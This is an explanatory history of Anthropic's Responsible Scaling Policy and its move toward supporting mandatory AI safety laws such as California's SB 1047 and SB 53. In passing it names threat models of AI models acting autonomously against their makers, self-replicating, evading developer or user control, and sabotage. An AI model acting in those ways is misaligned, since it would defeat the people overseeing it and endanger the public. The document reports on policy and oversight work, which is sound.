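# Anthropic's move from voluntary scaling policies to support for mandatory AI safety laws

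## The voluntary policy of 2023 and what Anthropic asked of governments

Anthropic, an American company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, develops the Claude family of AI models. It builds frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day), and much of its policy work concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that such a model causes mass casualties or very large damage. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of safety rules that it wrote for itself and hoped other companies would copy. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to enforce safety rules. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei had called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

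Anthropic may have changed its mind about binding rules between 2023 and 2026, or only about which rules to ask for and when. Amodei says the aim stayed the same while the politics changed. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", but that "they have felt like all that was possible". What Anthropic published and told legislators in 2023 provides a partial test of his explanation, since nobody at the company knew then how the politics would turn out.

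### How version 1.0 worked

In version 1.0 of the policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic thought a catastrophe could come either from people misusing a model, for example to build a biological weapon, or from a model acting on its own against its makers' intentions.

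Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it could produce some information related to bioweapons, but nothing both reliable and hard to find elsewhere. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic measured as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

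If a model had the capabilities of a given level, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. For ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before release, world-class experts had to spend at least many dozens of hours per topic trying to extract seriously dangerous help from the model, without success. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models."

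A rule like this is useless if the company discovers a dangerous capability only after it has finished training the model. So Anthropic promised to test models during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and added tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation that a model of the same ability would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic also aimed to set the warning line for its tests at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. If a model crossed that line just after passing a test, it would have at most four times the warning level of effective compute by the next test, leaving a safety margin of about 1.5 times.

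The margin works only if someone can tell where "six times" falls. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict this margin with its techniques and had relied on rough estimates.

If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were missing, training had to stop while staff checked whether the result was a false alarm. If it wasn't, training could resume only once Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

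When it announced the policy, Anthropic argued that a company that must pause until it solves a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it. It said that if every leading developer adopted the same rule, they would compete on safety in a "race to the top". Anthropic compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. The comparison is a little awkward, because an airliner needs a regulator's certificate before it can carry passengers, and the RSP did not require a regulator's approval.

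### What Amodei told the Senate and the Bletchley Park summit

In July 2023, two months before the policy came out, Amodei testified to the US Senate that legislation could mandate tests that AI models must pass before deployment, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. Such a requirement is close to what he asked for in 2026, which suggests that Anthropic's interest in binding rules did not begin that year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the testimony as proof that the company had long advocated regulation.

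Still, telling senators what a law could do takes a company very little effort compared with backing a particular bill. The testimony is therefore good evidence of what Amodei thought desirable in 2023, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would spend effort on.

In November 2023, Amodei presented the RSP to governments at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want Anthropic's text copied into law, since it was a first attempt and surely had flaws. He envisioned companies improving their policies through use while governments took the best parts and built testing and auditing regimes with real oversight. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), posted days after the summit, likewise said the RSP could guide regulators, but "crucially, not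 as an alternative to regulation".

### The dispute over delay

In October 2023, Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, published a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared such policies with risk management in other dangerous industries and found them vague, especially about how much risk was acceptable. He also worried that they would give governments a false sense that the risks were under control. The campaign group ControlAI argued that if companies offer to police themselves, governments can put off binding rules while the companies keep scaling.

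Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended the approach that same month in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a pause is hard to win and hard to keep if its advocates don't specify when it should end, whereas an RSP sets conditions for both stopping and resuming. He also argued that governments would find it easier to impose rules that leading companies had already accepted.

Anthropic's "prototype" answer addresses only what the company intended, while the critics were mostly worried about effects. A government can relax because a voluntary policy exists, whatever the company wanted. Later events give some support to both sides. Within months of Bletchley, California legislators were working on SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety policies of this general kind, as one would expect from Hubinger's argument. Amodei was still asking Congress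 for a testing law in November 2026, which fits the critics' concern, but Congress has had plenty of reasons for not passing one, and it would be hard to show that the RSP was among them.

### What "voluntary" means

A voluntary commitment here means a public promise that its maker can change without anyone else's consent, that no outside body has the authority to check, and that carries no penalty if broken. The RSP fits this definition closely, though the question of outside authority to check it has become more complicated.

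Anthropic's board can change the policy. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, but does not need the Trust's approval. Anthropic must publish any new version, and may do so on the day it takes effect.

In 2023 the checking was internal. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported each quarter to the board and the Trust. By 2026 outsiders had a role. The research organisation METR, which, as ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic draft the 2023 policy, examined the company's August 2026 assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold,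 which suggests that its review was independent.

The arrangement also had clear limits. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but it had no power to order Anthropic to do anything.

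In its October 2024 review, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0 of its scaling policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. That may well be right, and a three-day delay is minor, but Anthropic was judging its own lapses and extending a deadline it had missed.

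### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and the most recent entry in its changelog is version 3.4.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, tests at set intervals, a pause if safeguards lag |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six-month test interval; a general case that a model is far from danger replaces prespecified tests and the sixfold buffer |
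| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite: company plans separate from recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a note that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
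| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; at least 200 employees, no longer all cleared staff, see unredacted risk reports |

The central promise remained in the policy through all the changes up to 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with two lists, one of measures the company will take regardless of its rivals and a more demanding one that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),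 Anthropic says of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Some conditional promises to delay remain for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until it has matched their safety measures. The most likely situation falls between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" a delay.

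Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

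Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was meant to hold despite competition from other companies. A footnote explained that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". Anthropic did foresee loosening its rules in response to someone else's conduct, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

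The critics of 2023 were right that the promise was not firm. Anthropic dropped it in under two and a half years and, by its own account, before the competitive pressure had come. If developers will not pause because their rivals will not, a rule that binds all of them removes the obstacle. Anthropic drew this conclusion itself, saying that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Even readers who suspect that the company was looking for a respectable reason to drop an inconvenient promise can accept this reasoning, since a promise that a company can drop for convenience is also a poor substitute for a statute.

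The rewrite casts more doubt on the idea of a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still defends the idea, citing as evidence that rival companies take an interest in Anthropic's good practices once job candidates give them as the reason for choosing Anthropic. That is believable for practices that are easy to copy, but halting a training run is not easy, and version 3.0 rests on the assumption that others might not follow.

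Anthropic applied the new version in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quoted a stock market filing in which the company stated that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop because of that finding by itself, but the company slowed down anyway. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) added that the company would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing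 model before using it for research on the next.

A company can therefore pause even if no law or promise requires it to. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that will not give up its place at the frontier can pause alone only for about as long as its lead lasts, and some safety problems may take longer to fix.

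## SB 1047: penalties before harm or liability after it

Anthropic had supported regulation in general terms, but in 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, forced it to take a position on particular clauses. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored it. Anthropic agreed with Wiener and the sponsors that every frontier developer should have a written safety plan, but disagreed with them about when the state should be able to punish a developer for a bad one.

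Wiener's original text relied on pre-harm enforcement, meaning the state could penalise a developer for inadequate safety measures even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic preferred a deterrence model, in which a company chooses its own safety measures and is liable if defects in them lead to a catastrophe.

### What the bill first required

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version of the bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly ten times the computation used for any model of the time, and more than $100 million of computing power. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

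Before training such a model, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", a document much like Anthropic's RSP. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to specify tests sufficient to show that the developer had met this standard and describe when the developer would shut the model down. If an unreasonable risk remained after training, the developer could not release the model. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state, and from 2028 they would need an outside auditor's certificate before release.

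A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors, review developers' annual certifications and advise the Attorney General on violations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version also required the Division to issue guidance, standards and best practices. The Attorney General could sue for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $200 million excluding labour, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could order a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the fines required neither.

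The committee thought all this "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

### Anthropic's letter of 23 July 2024

In a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core": companies should have a plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work.

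In Anthropic's version, a developer of a model costing over $100 million would have to publish a protocol, but the state would have no say in its content. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the protocol would be one factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If defects in the protocol had materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause it.

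Anthropic defended this shared liability by contrasting AI developers with laptop makers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm.

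Several of Anthropic's other proposed changes would have given the state less information about what happened inside the companies. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division. It asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people handling the incident. It also wanted the whistleblower section to cover only employees who reported false statements or breaches of the protocol, because it feared that broader wording would encourage leaks of intellectual property for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. It said it did not mean to limit existing protections in California's Labor Code.

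The proposal has a gap, because a company that wrote an undemanding protocol and followed it would normally have broken no rule until a catastrophe happened. Since the state could punish a company for breaking its own promises, companies would also have had some reason to promise little. Anthropic was counting on the fear of liability to make them write stronger protocols. Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause, which the proposal would probably have allowed as long as the company published the new text.

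### Whether liability would be enough

Anthropic's case started from the premise that the field was immature. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. That is a good argument against a law that lists the tests a company must run, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which let developers choose their tests and set a standard for what the tests had to show.

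The deterrence model does not remove the ignorance either. Anthropic proposed liability for protocols that fell short of "best practices or relevant standards", so someone would still have to decide what best practice had been. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's letter leaves unclear who that would be, and that courts are almost certain to contain no experts in the field. Practice might have settled by the time a case reached court, and the court would at least know which safeguard had failed, but only because a catastrophe had revealed it.

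Anthropic also expected regulators to make mistakes. The Division would have had a broad, vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models, and Anthropic worried that rigid early rules would lock the industry into poor practices. The worry is reasonable, but regulating too late would be the worse error, because mass deaths, unlike a bad rule, cannot be reversed. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late."

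Timing is also a problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that if human-level AI was two or three years away, the state needed to start building its agencies at once, because that would take just as long. Anthropic itself saw a strong likelihood of catastrophic capabilities "in the near future". It is hard to hold that view and be relaxed about when the state acquires expertise. An inexperienced agency may do badly at first, but abolishing it would not make the state more experienced.

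Anthropic was surely right that developers know more about their models than officials do. But a developer that knows how to make a model safer may still lack a reason to pay for it, and Anthropic said in the same letter that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. The public also benefits from a company's knowledge only if some of it gets out. As the LessWrong post noted, the bill protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic's wording would have removed that protection from the bill, though these employees would be the ones most worth hearing from if the company's protocol had missed a danger.

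So the argument depends heavily on liability to supply the missing incentive, which is its weakest point. Another commenter on the post imagined a developer with access to $5 billion. If its model does $1 billion in damage, the developer can pay, and the threat of paying should make it careful. If the damage is $400 billion, it can pay only 1.25% of it. On those figures, a safeguard that cut the chance of the larger catastrophe by one percentage point would reduce the public's expected losses by $4 billion but the company's by only $50 million. A company that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend $100 million on that safeguard.

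The commenter concluded that the law has to penalise the risk itself, just as nuclear plant operators can be penalised for unsafe practices that never cause an accident. Another participant suggested compulsory insurance instead. That could work if insurers priced the risk accurately, but this is hard to do for an event that has never happened.

Anthropic thought its approach would appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But the danger would fall mostly on other people, and liability provides compensation after people have died, which does not help them. The exception for imminent catastrophic risk helps a little, because it would let the state step in earlier, but without the Division it is not obvious who in the state government would have noticed the danger.

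The deterrence model still fits the smaller disasters that the bill covered, such as a $500 million cyberattack that a rich developer could pay for. It is a poor fit for the largest disasters, which were the main reason for the bill.

### The amendments and the letter of 21 August

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed them for the organization in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

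| Subject | Bill in June 2024 | Anthropic's request in July | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Company decides what its protocol contains; quality counts after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
| Action before harm | Fines of up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost | Only for failing to publish or follow the protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Fines only for harm or imminent risk; court orders still possible earlier |
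| State body | New Frontier Model Division | No Division | No Division; an existing agency issues guidance and binding rules for auditors |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | No extension |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, including contractors | Employees only, on false statements or breaches of the protocol | Lighter duties for contractors, otherwise still broad |
| Cloud companies' checks on customers | Required | Removed | Kept |

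The biggest change was to enforcement. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Legislators seem to have limited fines more than Anthropic asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that lied about its protocol even if no harm followed. According to Calvin, developers now faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, which left court orders as the main tool in other cases.

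Six days later, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between its own version and the original, and judged, without being certain, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It valued requiring companies to have a protocol and be honest about it, since nothing at the time stopped them from misleading the public about their safety tests. It also liked that the bill linked liability to the quality of a company's protocol, and thought the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

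Anthropic's remaining concerns were mostly about what the state could still do before any harm occurred. The Attorney General could seek court orders to enforce the whole bill. The bill also required audits, and the Government Operations Agency, which had inherited some of the Division's powers, could set binding requirements for the auditors. Anthropic found it unclear how these provisions would interact, though it did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement. It also repeated its complaints about the bill's rules on incident deadlines, whistleblowers and cloud customers. Overall, it thought the burdens would be manageable if the executive branch acted judiciously.

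Amodei offered the letter as a list of pros and cons to inform Governor Newsom's decision, without endorsing the bill or asking him to sign it. He objected to prescriptive rules but wrote that they might make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years".

### The veto

Anthropic had predicted in July that its changes would broaden support for the bill, but they did not win over the bill's most powerful opponents. Fortune (2024) reported that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill and that OpenAI came out against it the week after the amendments, arguing that such rules should be federal. Elon Musk backed it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, acknowledged "great improvements" but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. They agreed with Anthropic that safety science was immature but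 went further, concluding that there was not yet enough evidence for such a restrictive law.

The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He thought any such law should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

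Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. He suspected that the real motive was lobbying, worry about the industry or presidential ambitions, but these are guesses. His objection to regulating AI by use is easier to assess, and it is a good one. Once a developer releases a general-purpose model, people can put it to almost any use, and a developer that has released the weights cannot control those uses.

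Newsom was closer to the bill's sponsors than to Anthropic on whether the state should act before harm occurs. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for proactive guardrails. He did not mention the audits or court orders that still concerned Anthropic. The sponsors had won Anthropic's qualified approval by giving up most pre-harm enforcement, but Newsom still did not sign the bill. It is impossible to know whether the legislature would have passed the original version.

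### How people judged Anthropic's part

Opinion of Anthropic was mixed among the bill's supporters. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten based on anonymous sources in the campaign, says that the company "dithered" over an earlier version but supported the bill after legislators took its feedback into account. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, reported that Anthropic's recommended changes had loosened legal liability, and described a different bill as "also defanged". The LessWrong post had already said that Anthropic's July requests were not what one would expect from a company whose major concern was existential risk, though its author was unsure whether the bill was good on balance.

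The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), one of the most prominent opponents of the bill, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Many opponents called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies, an accusation that included Anthropic even though its support was lukewarm.

In December 2026, Amodei replied on X to an advocate of strong AI rules who had criticised Anthropic's record. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that he described the company's approach to SB 1047 and later bills as pragmatic. He said Anthropic had sought the strictest workable rules that political conditions allowed, and had drawn criticism from opponents of regulation and some safety advocates.

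This is a participant's recollection, written more than two years afterwards in defence of his own company, and the letters of 2024 support only part of it. Anthropic did tell legislators that dropping peripheral provisions would win the bill more support. But it spent much more space arguing that pre-harm enforcement was the wrong approach for such a young field, and it did not describe such enforcement as desirable but unattainable. A company in the middle of a negotiation may not write down all its reasons, so the letters aren't conclusive, but they suggest that politics was not the only thing that changed. Amodei's call for mandatory tests in June 2026 came a little under two years after he told Newsom that prescriptive rules might suit a more mature industry in two or three years.

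### "The case for targeted regulation"

A month after the veto, on 31 October 2024, Anthropic published its own principles in *The case for targeted regulation*. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, that is, by the end of April 2026, because AI was improving quickly. On one test of real-world programming problems, the best score had risen from under 2% to 49% in a year, and Anthropic expected the same skills to help with cyberattacks.

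Anthropic said it had been positive about SB 1047 overall, but that the bill was imperfect and had failed to win over enough of the people involved. When it endorsed SB 53 the following year, Anthropic (2025) said it had considered the lessons of that failure. It would have preferred a federal law, which could also pre-empt state laws, but it doubted that Congress would act quickly enough and wanted state regulation as a backstop.

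Anthropic asked for transparency, incentives for better safety practices, and simplicity. Transparency meant requiring companies to publish policies like the RSP and risk evaluations of each new generation of models, with some way to verify what they said. Simplicity meant imposing no burden that did not help prevent the risks in question, because Anthropic feared that illogical rules would discredit the whole cause.

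When it asked for incentives, Anthropic also acknowledged that transparency "alone does not guarantee robust policies", because a company could declare very weak ones. It suggested, among other possible remedies, that regulators could name the threats a policy must address or "specify the standards an RSP must meet". In July it had told California that the state should not prescribe a protocol's contents. Three months later it was willing to consider such requirements, though it said it was uncertain about the exact mechanism and insisted only that it be flexible.

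## Laws that require disclosure and laws that require passing a test

A transparency law makes an AI company publish its safety rules and test results. The company can still release a model with alarming test results as long as it reports them honestly. A testing law also requires the results to be good enough and lets the government act if they are not.

In late 2024 Anthropic seemed to be moving towards supporting a testing law. Its October essay had suggested that regulators might set standards for safety policies, and in November Amodei said that testing would have to become mandatory. But the proposal Anthropic published in July 2025 required only disclosure, as did the state laws it supported that year. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei as still calling transparency legislation "the right place to start".

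### Why disclosure came first

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. Agreeing on proper standards could take months to years, and Anthropic wanted disclosure in the meantime.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help build biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. Based on Anthropic's experience with its RSP, he thought a company following a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. Such a list is harder to revise in a statute than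 in a company's own policy.

A testing law based on the risks listed in Anthropic's 2025 proposal could have missed cyberattacks. The proposal would have required every company's safety framework to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from misaligned models acting autonomously. It did not list cyberattacks, which less than a year later were Amodei's main evidence for stricter regulation.

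A legislature can require tests and leave an agency to choose and update them. Amodei's argument is a good reason to keep the details of the tests out of the statute, but a weaker reason to have no mandatory tests. A shortage of qualified testers would be a better reason to wait, but Anthropic asked for mandatory evaluation in June 2026 even though it thought the shortage still existed.

### The July 2025 proposal

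Anthropic wanted the rules to cover only the largest developers. It suggested identifying them by a combination of measures such as computing power, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and gave example cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The government would review the cutoffs periodically.

Each covered company would publish a safety framework, called a "secure development framework", explaining how it assessed and reduced unreasonable risks, and would certify that it was following the framework. When it released a model, it would also publish a system card summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards. Companies could redact sensitive information from both documents.

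Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance. Because lying would be a clear legal violation, existing whistleblower protections would apply, and enforcement would focus on deliberate misconduct. Requiring disclosure by law would also make it permanent, since the leading companies already published such documents voluntarily and could stop at any time.

### SB 53

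Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another of Senator Wiener's bills, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to everyone who trains such a model, but most apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

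A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades its developer's or user's control. It seems to exclude a cyberattack that a person closely directs with a model's help.

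A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. The company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

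With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

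The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Anthropic's July 2024 wording for SB 1047 would not have protected them in that case. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

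Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Violations include making false statements, failing to publish required documents or report incidents, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Some earlier accounts of the bill give a higher figure because amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Fines under the June 2024 version of SB 1047 could have been far larger, because their limit rose with the cost of developing the model.

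Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description is harsh, because SB 1047 let developers choose their own tests.

Anthropic also asked for three improvements to SB 53. It worried that the compute threshold could miss some powerful models, and it wanted companies to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. SB 53 only has California's Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. Anthropic returned to all three points in its June 2026 proposals.

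Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025) announced a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control over AI. The RSP remained a separate voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it.

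This separation limits how far SB 53 can hold Anthropic to its promises. The state can penalise the company for breaking its compliance framework or for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a promise that appears only in the RSP is still voluntary. Anthropic said the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic openly dropped the RSP's central promise to pause.

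### New York, Illinois and the eighteen-month deadline

Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share a template, with similar definitions and thresholds. Illinois also requires independent audits, the first state to do so according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

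The eighteen months Anthropic gave governments in October 2024 ran out at the end of April 2026. By then California's law had been in force for four months, and New York had passed its own in late 2025, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May, a month after the deadline, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

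Two states had therefore given Anthropic much of the transparency it wanted, but it still did not have the federal law it preferred. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that federal legislation had largely stalled. California's law also did not set the standards for safety policies that Anthropic had suggested in 2024.

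### The June 2026 proposals

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that it showed frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity and could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after.

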